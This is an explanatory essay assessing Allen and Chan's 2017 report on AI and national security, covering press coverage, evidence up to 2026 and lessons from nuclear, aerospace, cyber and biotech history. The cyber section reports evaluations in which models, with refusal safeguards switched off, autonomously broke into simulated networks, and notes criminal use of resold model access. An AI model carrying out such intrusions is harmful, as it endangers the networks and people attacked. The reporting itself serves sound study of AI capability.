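# Allen and Chan's claim that AI rivals nuclear weapons in military impact

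## What did Allen and Chan claim in 2017?

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* is a 132-page study of how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the security of the United States. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published it in July 2017. Allen and Chan argued that future AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They studied the history of those four technologies for guidance on policy and made eleven recommendations to the US government. Much of the press coverage that summer focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons. The nuclear analogy, meaning reasoning about AI policy from the history of nuclear weapons, is a smaller part of the report than the headlines suggested.

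### Who wrote it, and for whom

Allen and Chan were graduate students, each taking a joint degree at the Kennedy School, which teaches public policy, and Harvard Business School. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, advised them. Their client was Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The choice of client influenced the report. They addressed most of their recommendations to particular American bodies, such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Council, and judged a technology's importance by its effect on American institutions.

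Although Allen and Chan wrote the 2017 report for a client, the opinions in it are theirs alone and do not represent the position of Harvard, IARPA or the US government.

### AI as it stood in 2017

The AI of the time was good at single tasks. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Software could recognise objects in photographs well enough that defence and intelligence agencies were starting to try it on satellite images. Most of this progress came from machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a Reddit question-and-answer session covered by Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017), Allen called single-task systems "Narrow AI" and said that general AI, which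 could do any intellectual work a person can, would need techniques beyond those then in use.

Surveyed experts expected general AI to be decades away. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey that Allen and Chan cited, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they approached, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040, and the groups' medians ranged from 2040 to 2050. In 2016, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers about a harder standard, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years.

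These dates are rough estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is logically much the same question, the 50% date was 122 years away. The researchers also expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots were doing so by the end of 2022.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, was further off still. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave it a 75% chance of arriving within thirty years of human-level AI. Allen and Chan discussed it, but their main claim does not depend on it. They thought machine learning could already automate much of the labour in satellite imagery analysis and cyber defence in 2017, and they expected the larger changes to come from further progress in machine learning.

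### One claim at several strengths

Allen and Chan stated their central claim with varying degrees of certainty. In the executive summary, they wrote that future progress gives AI "the potential to be a transformative national security technology", which would put it level with the other four. Two lines later, they wrote that this progress "will be at least equally impactful". They also made a claim of intermediate strength, that AI is "likely" to be transformative. In the first of their historical lessons, they said the implications of AI for national security "will be revolutionary, not merely different".

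Anyone checking the claim has to pick one of these versions. The version about potential is close to irrefutable, because a technology can have potential and never realise it. "Likely" means better than even odds, so a disappointing outcome would count against that version without proving it wrong. "Will be at least equally impactful" is an unqualified forecast that AI's impact will match or exceed that of nuclear weapons. Allen and Chan introduce this last version with "We argue", which suggests that they meant it as their thesis, so it is probably the one to judge them by.

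The summary states the claim twice, both times about *future progress* in AI. Allen and Chan did not claim that the systems of 2017 already rivaled nuclear weapons, and they gave no year by which later systems would.

### What they were comparing

Allen and Chan wrote that each of the four earlier technologies had brought "significant changes" to how the US national security community set its strategy and priorities, organised itself and divided up its resources. In their sense, a military technology has a transformative impact if it greatly changes how a country plans, organises and pays for its security.

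Allen and Chan judged how transformative a technology was by how much it changed strategy, not by its explosive power, so their list includes computers. It also includes biotechnology, although the United States responded to cheaper and simpler bioweapons by giving up its own. By this measure, renouncing a weapon counts as much as building one, because both change strategy. Allen and Chan considered destructiveness separately, as part of what can be called a technology profile, along with cost, complexity, how hard the technology is to monitor, and how far it is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. Technologies with very different profiles can be equally transformative. The two also considered the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking easier or harder relative to defending.

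The measure requires only new strategies, new offices and large shifts in spending, so the claim is easier to meet than it sounds to someone who reads that AI rivals nuclear weapons and pictures something that could level a city. Institutions can make all these changes because of a belief, even a false one. If a defence ministry becomes convinced that a rival is gaining an edge from AI, it may reorganise itself and rewrite its plans before AI has decided a single battle, and AI will have met the measure. This is perhaps less of a flaw than it looks, because nuclear weapons have shaped strategy ever since 1945 without any state using one in war again. But evidence of reorganisation and spending alone cannot show that the technology works.

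The claim is broad in another way too, because the change did not have to come through weapons. Allen and Chan described three routes:

- **Military superiority:** AI would create new capabilities, including better autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision), and would make existing capabilities affordable to weaker states and armed groups.
- **Information superiority:** AI would make it much easier to collect and analyse data, and also to fabricate it.
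- **Economic superiority:** AI could start a new industrial revolution, after which a small country with a technical lead might count for more than a populous one without it.

The economic route treats AI as a general-purpose technology that raises productivity across many industries, as electricity did, rather than as a weapon. Older general-purpose technologies would also do well on this measure. Railways, for example, changed how nineteenth-century armies mobilised and how their staffs planned for war, but nobody would call them a rival to nuclear weapons.

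### What would count as failure

The 2017 report gives no threshold for "significant", and its use of "equally" is ambiguous. It may mean that AI will pass the same yes-or-no test that the other four technologies passed, or that AI will produce as much change as they did. The second reading requires a scale for ranking nuclear weapons against biotechnology, and the report's summary doesn't contain one.

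The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for Congress with the same title as Allen and Chan's paper, offers a usable line between evolutionary and revolutionary effects. It reported that a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, while a larger number expected an effect that was at least evolutionary, if not revolutionary. A minimal effect would clearly contradict Allen and Chan's claim. By their own measure, a merely evolutionary effect should contradict it too, even if every unit used AI every day. AI would then help armed forces do what they already did, only faster and at lower cost. Existing commands would buy it out of existing budgets, and nobody would have to rethink a strategy.

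The claim could also take years to fail. Governments might reorganise around AI in anticipation, find that the systems disappoint, and undo the new offices and budgets a few years later. Even if lasting change came, it would be hard to attribute to AI. AI runs on computers, which are one of the four precedents, so a sceptic could attribute much of the change to the continuing computer revolution. And since the forecast has no deadline, a defender can always reply that the change has not come yet. Nuclear weapons changed American strategy within about a decade, while computers took several decades, so how long to wait depends on which precedent AI resembles.

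### How the press reported it

On 19 July 2017 the magazine WIRED published Tom Simonite's story *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (Simonite, 2017). Simonite began with the 1899 treaty that banned the military use of aircraft and soon lapsed, and quoted Allen: "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible". In the second paragraph he reported Allen and Chan's conclusion that the effect of autonomous robots and similar technologies on warfare and diplomacy "could rival that of nuclear weapons". "Could" matches the most cautious of Allen and Chan's wordings, but Simonite didn't explain how they measured the effect, and without that explanation most readers will take "as much as nukes" to be about destruction.

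Five weeks later, The Washington Times (2017) went much further. The reporter, Bill Gertz, opened by saying that AI "is revolutionizing warfare and espionage" much as nuclear arms once had, and that it "ultimately could destroy humanity". The first statement presents a forecast about future progress as a report on the present. The second puts human extinction in the same sentence as the nuclear comparison, implying that AI and nuclear weapons are alike in their capacity to destroy. Allen and Chan had attached that danger to general AI and superintelligence, and had introduced it with the words "Speculative but plausible hypotheses suggest". Gertz quoted this further down and included the comparison with aircraft later still, but he never mentioned computers or biotechnology as precedents. Among its smaller errors, the article describes the two students as "AI experts" and calls AlphaGo "a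 South Korean program", although the South Korean was the player it defeated.

Nextgov, which covers technology in the US government, reported on Allen and Chan's paper without mentioning nuclear weapons. Its reporter wrote that AI would force the US military to reassess its major strategies, which is much closer to what Allen and Chan were measuring. But the article said this of AI "even in its current state", which is more than they had claimed.

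Allen, like some journalists, narrowed the comparison. In *Putin and Musk are right*, a CNN opinion piece of 5 September 2017, he wrote that AI research is "likely to deliver a revolution in military technology on par with" aircraft and nuclear weapons, and left out the other two precedents. He was responding to Vladimir Putin, who had said days earlier that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and to a tweet by Elon Musk about a third world war, so the two most warlike comparisons suited the occasion. The executive summary also emphasises nuclear weapons in places. They come first in its list of precedents, and Allen and Chan expected governments to consider measures "perhaps as radical as those considered in the early decades of nuclear weapons".

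Leaving out computers and biotechnology also left out much of the commercial side of the argument. Allen and Chan stressed that most advances in AI came from companies and universities, and that private funding far exceeded the US government's. This describes computing fairly well, but not the early atomic bomb, which was a secret state project. A reader who thinks only of the bomb will imagine a few governments guarding a scarce, expensive weapon. In the session that Nextgov covered, Allen worried about nearly the opposite. He said stealth technology had been so expensive and complicated that "nobody else can do it", whereas AI "might be cheap and easy and widely available", and rivals who bought it off the shelf could make obsolete much of what the US military had spent heavily on.

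## How was AI supposed to transform military power, and how much of that has happened?

Most of Allen and Chan's scenarios depend on software doing work that now requires trained people. Armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on specialists such as pilots, hackers and analysts, who are scarce and take years to replace. Software that does part of their work lets the same staff do more of it. If it does all of the work, money becomes the main limit, and a country or an armed group can buy a capability that it could never have staffed.

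Allen and Chan offered the scenarios as provocations, not as firm predictions, so one failed scenario does not refute their thesis. But they use the scenarios to explain how AI would come to rival nuclear weapons in military impact, so if none came true, little of their thesis would remain. For each scenario, the evidence has to show both that the change has happened and that AI caused it.

### Cheap drones in large numbers

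Allen and Chan expected robots to become cheap enough for weaker states and armed groups to buy in bulk. They wrote that a military could buy one million drones for the price of one high-end aircraft, and perhaps closer to one billion if prices kept falling. They imagined millions of drones, each with the range of a migrating goose, attacking an aircraft-carrier group, and thought some of the equipment the United States relied on might become obsolete.

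These numbers are too high. At $1,000 per drone, a $100 million fighter costs as much as 100,000 drones, while a million drones would cost $1 billion. This error barely affects the argument, since 100,000 explosive drones would still seriously threaten a carrier group. The billion figure is best ignored, because even a $1 billion aircraft would equal a billion drones only if each drone cost $1, which would barely cover the battery.

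Ukraine has since shown what mass production of drones looks like. President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million a year in July 2026, with a target of 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). That is about 27,000 a day. Official purchasing figures also point to fast growth. According to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, by October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times the number it had ordered by that point in 2025, and deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times the earlier level. (That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% of the headline.)

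Few of these drones have close to the range that Allen and Chan imagined. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, roughly one in ninety of the 10 million drones is long-range.

It is much less clear how far AI is responsible. The total of 10 million drones does not show how many could select a target without a human. A pilot steers the typical small attack drone of this war by live video. Some models can steer themselves for the last stretch if jamming cuts the link, but only towards a target the pilot has already picked, so they are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Each drone still occupies a pilot while it flies, so AI has not saved the labour it was supposed to save. Drone numbers grew because motors,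 cameras and batteries were cheap.

Autonomy is spreading, though from a low base. In November 2026 the manufacturer TENCORE was only moving towards mass production of an autonomy module for ground robots, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). The savings figure in the title comes from combat units' statistics. Ukraine's military considers faster innovation crucial, including in AI and autonomous systems, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. That sounds more like a description of what the military needs than of what its units already have. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but so far this is better evidence for the military impact of cheap electronics than for that of AI.

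### Cyberattacks limited by money

In 2017 a sophisticated cyberattack took a skilled team a long time. The standard example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Allen and Chan expected AI to take over the skilled work, so that attackers would be limited by their budgets rather than by the number of experts they could hire. They suggested that a future Stuxnet might cost only "hundreds or thousands of dollars".

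The closest test of this idea comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every completed run. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The fastest of that model's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

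The conditions favoured the attacker. The company network was a simulation with no security staff watching it, the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The $168 price falls within Allen and Chan's range, but it leaves out what OpenAI spent on developing the model. The task was also easier than Stuxnet's attack on a centrifuge plant. Stuxnet's makers had to get it onto machines with no internet connection and had to know how particular industrial equipment would behave.

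Results on real products are more mixed. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular had the model attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". An operation like Stuxnet would presumably rank near the top in difficulty.

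Still, the change has been fast. No model had completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026, and Zero Energy was beaten within eight months. Cheaper models tend to follow. The institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. One run on a simulated network cost between about $1.19 and $85, depending on the model. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, downloadable models would match the Astra results by about the middle of 2027. But the institute measured frontier progress only up to February 2026, and warned that the lag could not be used to predict whether open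 models would reproduce the larger jumps since then.

Outside the laboratory, attackers have started to make the saving that Allen and Chan described, though mainly in less sophisticated attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take software that professionals wrote to test defences and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency added that they exploit no new kinds of weakness, that they are easy to detect, and that good basic security would stop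 nearly all of them.

The offence-defence balance seems to favour attackers for now. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, while a defender who gives an immature system control of a live network may break the network. But AI also finds flaws for the people who repair them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its "marked rise". It is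 too early to say whether the balance will shift again once organisations have installed the repairs.

### Automated intelligence analysis

In 2017, American intelligence agencies collected far more data than their analysts could examine, and Allen and Chan expected machine learning to work through it. In one of their scenarios, a country with much better AI analysis gains a decisive strategic advantage. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested this idea at full scale.

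The main tool was the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. With its help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

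A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners prepare much of a first day's list before a war starts, so 86 seconds isn't how long anyone had to judge each target. The figures also don't include an estimate of what the same staff would have managed without Maven. Even so, analysts working by hand probably could not have kept up such a pace for a month. Of the five scenarios, this is the one in which AI most clearly did what Allen and Chan envisioned.

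Maven removed the bottleneck of finding targets, but it did not give the United States a decisive advantage over Iran. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Americans still had to work out which strikes would advance their war aims, which was harder than finding targets.

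Faster analysis may also have made mistakes more likely. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the military's intelligence record did not reflect changes to the site.

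How much AI was to blame is disputed. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that also blamed staffing cuts, but the newsletter is partisan and its headline goes further than the findings it describes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if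 Claude was used* (2026).

These accounts are less contradictory than they look. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an outdated record, and a human can approve the result without having time to question it. In the hours that AI saves, an analyst might have noticed that a building had become a school. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. Militaries could also use AI to catch these errors, but in Lewis's experience they rarely ask for such tools. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

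### Forgery and trust

Forging a convincing recording used to take a studio and specialists. Allen and Chan expected AI to make forged audio and video better and cheaper, until people and institutions could no longer trust what they saw and heard. People might believe false recordings. They might also stop believing true ones once they knew how easy forgery was, which would help anyone whom a genuine recording had caught doing wrong.

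Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million on promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was about $60,000 at most. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90% of the advertisements. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

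Some of these advertisements used AI in place of stock footage, which deceives nobody about anything important. Others were forgeries, including one that showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas giving a monologue that never took place. The spending total includes both kinds, and it measures what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, not what the forgeries cost to make or how many people they fooled.

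None of these figures measures an effect on belief. To measure one, researchers would have to show forged videos to one group of voters and genuine videos to a comparable group, then test whether the first group came to believe something false and whether it afterwards doubted genuine videos more. A national fall in trust would be even harder to attribute to forgery, because trust in politicians and the press had many other reasons to fall. The midterms confirmed that forgery is now cheap and common, but whether it has eroded trust is still unknown.

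Election spending figures also have little bearing on military power. Allen and Chan worried that a forged voice might deceive someone in a military chain of command, as well as voters. An officer who receives a strange order can call back on another line or ask for a code, which a voter watching an advertisement cannot do. The spending figures don't measure how well such checks work.

### A national lead that reinforces itself

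The last scenario belongs to the economic route. If AI can do research, the country with the best AI will make discoveries faster, including discoveries about AI, so its lead will keep growing. Allen and Chan imagined a small country becoming more powerful than a populous one. That country would have to get ahead early, because countries that start behind would fall further behind.

So far, the leaders in AI are all large countries. The strongest public models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. DeepMind is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014, so its work mostly adds to the American lead.

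OpenAI has published the clearest evidence that AI is starting to speed up AI research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A laboratory that automates half of these tasks will not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half and experiments still need computers and time.

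In the same season, Google DeepMind gave a more sober account, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a company leader, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, or he may have made a bolder claim in an interview than the company would when reporting measurements.

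OpenAI's progress itself shows one sign of acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's models' error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The cause can't be determined from this figure, but it could be AI's help with research, more computing power or new ideas from people.

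Even a real acceleration would not give one country a growing lead unless its rivals missed out on it. Chinese laboratories also use AI for research, and American companies sell access to their models abroad. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber skills, at least up to February 2026, which is evidence against a self-reinforcing lead. This evidence is imperfect because it compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and because the leading companies do not release their strongest systems.

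Ukraine comes closest to the other half of the scenario, in which technology makes up for a smaller population. It has held off a much larger neighbour with the help of millions of drones, but also with foreign weapons and money. Most of what its drone pilots do doesn't depend on a lead in AI.

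## What did the authors learn from four earlier technologies, and was their advice followed?

Allen and Chan's scenarios describe what AI might do to military power. To work out what the US government should do about it, they studied the history of nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber technology and biotechnology. They treated all four as management problems, asking how hard each technology was to control and how well American officials had controlled it.

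### The technology profile

Allen and Chan rated each of the four technologies, and then AI, on the same five dimensions. A technology's cost and complexity determine how many states or armed groups can get it, and restricting a strongly dual-use technology also hurts civilian industry.

| | Destructive potential | Cost | Complexity | Dual-use | Difficulty of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
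| Nuclear | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Aerospace | High | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Cyber | Moderate | Low for simple attacks | Varied | High | High |
| Biotechnology | High | Low and falling | Moderate | High | High |
| AI | High | Varied, potentially low | Varied, potentially low | High | High |

The entries for AI follow Allen and Chan's ratings. Those for the older technologies condense the historical record and do not reproduce their labels.

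Nuclear weapons are the most destructive of the five technologies, but they also give governments physical things to control. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, expensive plants, many of which satellites and inspectors can find. Allen and Chan saw little in AI that governments could control in this way. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and the methods that sort holiday photographs also sort satellite images. So they called AI's profile a possible "worst-case scenario", though they thought precautions might still improve it.

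A Chinese military scholar told Allen much the same thing a year later. Allen quotes him in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The scholar favoured something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics, but expected it to be uniquely difficult because "AI is low-cost and can be disseminated easily and cannot be monitored easily".

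The rating for cost now needs splitting in two, because developing the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, while running a copy of a released model is cheap. Allen wrote in 2019 that, military uses aside, national competition over AI would probably centre on the semiconductor industry. At the time the American company Nvidia designed most of the world's graphics processors, the usual chips for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them. A government can count chips and restrict their sale, so it does have a way to control AI after all, at least at the most expensive stage.

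Allen and Chan also scored US policy on each older technology against three goals: keeping the technological lead, supporting peaceful use and controlling catastrophic risk. These goals can conflict. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology abroad, which promoted peaceful use but also spread knowledge useful for making bombs. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. The scores for catastrophic risk are also hard to interpret because no one knows how much of the avoidance of nuclear war was due to policy and how much to luck.

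### Arms races and the ban on bombing from the air

Allen and Chan drew five lessons from the cases. One is that governments cannot always avoid arms races but can manage them. Their example of a race that nobody could prevent is military aviation. A peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban in 1899, but in Allen and Chan's account the powers abandoned it at the second conference, in 1907, once they had seen what aircraft could do in war.

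That account is not quite accurate. The 1899 ban covered dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons and similar craft, so armies could still use these craft for scouting. It expired in September 1905. The 1907 conference renewed it until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The declaration is therefore still formally in force, according to a commentary by the legal scholars Schindler and Toman in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*.

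The renewal failed because most of the great powers did not ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the states that ratified the first ban, but does not list Britain at all. Britain and the United States ratified the second ban, of 1907, while Austria-Hungary signed without ratifying and the five powers that had ratified the first ban stayed out. Schindler and Toman attribute this to progress in flight between the two conferences, which had made the great powers more cautious about giving it up.

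The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a non-party entered the war. So it placed no limit on anyone in the First World War. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935. Italy, which never joined, invaded two months later and bombed Ethiopia from the air.

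Allen and Chan's lesson still holds after the correction, and may even be stronger. The diplomats did renew their ban, but it made no difference because most of the states likely to fight a major war in Europe had not accepted it. Anyone judging a future treaty on military AI should look first at who has ratified it.

Allen and Chan use the nuclear arms race as evidence that governments can manage a race they failed to prevent. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on missiles, which each side could check by counting the other's silos and submarines from space. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the first limits came after more than twenty years of racing, too late to help if the race had gone wrong early, and the stockpile kept growing for over a decade afterwards.

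### Who answers for safety

Allen and Chan found that safety improved when the government made a particular organisation responsible for it and gave that organisation money, skilled staff and real authority. They contrasted nuclear weapons with nuclear submarines.

For the first decades of the Cold War, nobody with enough power put the safety of American nuclear weapons first. Engineers at the weapons laboratories pressed for better protection against accidents, but many officers worried that extra safety devices would stop a bomb from working when needed. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

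Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme for about three decades. He controlled the design of the reactors and personally interviewed the officers who would operate them. The Navy has never had a reactor meltdown at sea, but it lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*. After losing *Thresher*, it set up a separate programme to certify that hulls and seawater systems were safe.

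The two groups are hard to compare directly because they had different incentives. In a reactor accident, the navy would lose a submarine and its crew, so making reactors safer mostly served military performance too. Safety and performance were harder to reconcile in bombs, since whatever makes a bomb less likely to explode by accident may also make it less likely to explode on purpose. Rickover's authority surely helped, but he had the easier problem. Military AI presents both kinds of problem. Commanders have every reason to fix a drone that attacks its own side, but much less reason to welcome a human check that slows down targeting.

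Rickover's office also built the reactors whose safety it was responsible for. That is slightly at odds with Allen and Chan's recommendation, drawn from this history, to create dedicated safety organisations. The navy's record is better evidence for giving safety staff power over a design than for putting them in a separate office.

### Giving up a weapon

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. Allen and Chan took this as evidence that a country's interests change with technology. The United States had led in developing these weapons, but they were becoming cheap and simple enough for much weaker states to build, and a country that already had nuclear weapons gained little from them. By giving up its own, the United States could try to make all biological weapons illegitimate.

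The same reasoning might lead the strongest military power to restrict the uses of AI that would help its weaker enemies most. The argument is good, but Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was an easy one, because American commanders had never relied much on weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather. They would find it harder to give up AI that locates targets.

Soviet leaders saw an opportunity in the same technology. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its own programme. The idea that "interests change with technology" is therefore of limited help in predicting how a rival's interests will change.

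The remaining two lessons are more general. The first is that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies, as when the United States proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The second is that a government has to both promote and restrain the commercial use of a powerful technology.

### Four cases, all transformative and all American

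Allen and Chan picked four technologies that had already proved transformative, so the cases are nearly useless as evidence that AI will be transformative too. Estimating that would require a list of technologies that had looked equally promising early on, including the failures. The list would include the nuclear-powered aircraft, on which the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 without ever flying one under nuclear power. It would also include AI itself. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects such as a driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. It produced some useful computing but nothing like the machine intelligence its planners had promised.

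The objection is less damaging to the lessons themselves, since Allen and Chan used the cases mainly to ask how to manage a transformative technology. If AI is one, these are the right examples to study. But officials have to act before they know whether it is. Because the sample contains only successes, it illustrates the harm of neglecting a technology but not the harm of reorganising a defence ministry around one that disappoints.

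Four cases are also a small sample, and they are not independent. Long-range missiles, for instance, are part of the history of both aerospace and nuclear weapons.

The scorecard also has an American bias, because keeping the US lead counts as a success. The Chinese officials Allen met in 2018 saw that lead as the problem. In the CNAS report, he quotes a Chinese general, Ding Xiangrong, who wanted new technology to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". Allen found that the Chinese government hoped to use AI to leapfrog the United States, which it expected to keep spending heavily on older systems such as aircraft carriers.

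One country's pursuit of a technological lead affects how its rivals behave. Allen reported that American restrictions on semiconductor sales had strengthened the Chinese leadership's determination to become self-reliant. Judging the advice separately on technological lead and catastrophic risk can therefore miss the possibility that improving one worsens the other.

Allen and Chan acknowledged that AI differs from their four cases in important ways, including the leading role of private companies. Bing Xu, a co-founder of the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime, drew the same contrast in December 2018. He said, "Historically, governments would dominate nuclear, rocket, and comparable technologies", and considered his company lucky to be working on AI in the private sector.

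### What happened to the eleven recommendations

The recommendations follow the three goals of the scorecard:

- **Technological lead:** The Pentagon should run war games about AI, pay for long-term strategic analysis, choose research that gives a lasting advantage, and invest with the intelligence agencies in "counter-AI", meaning ways to defeat an enemy's AI and protect one's own.
- **Peaceful and commercial use:** The government should spend more on basic research, ask companies what dual-use AI they could offer, and give more money to In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture-capital fund.
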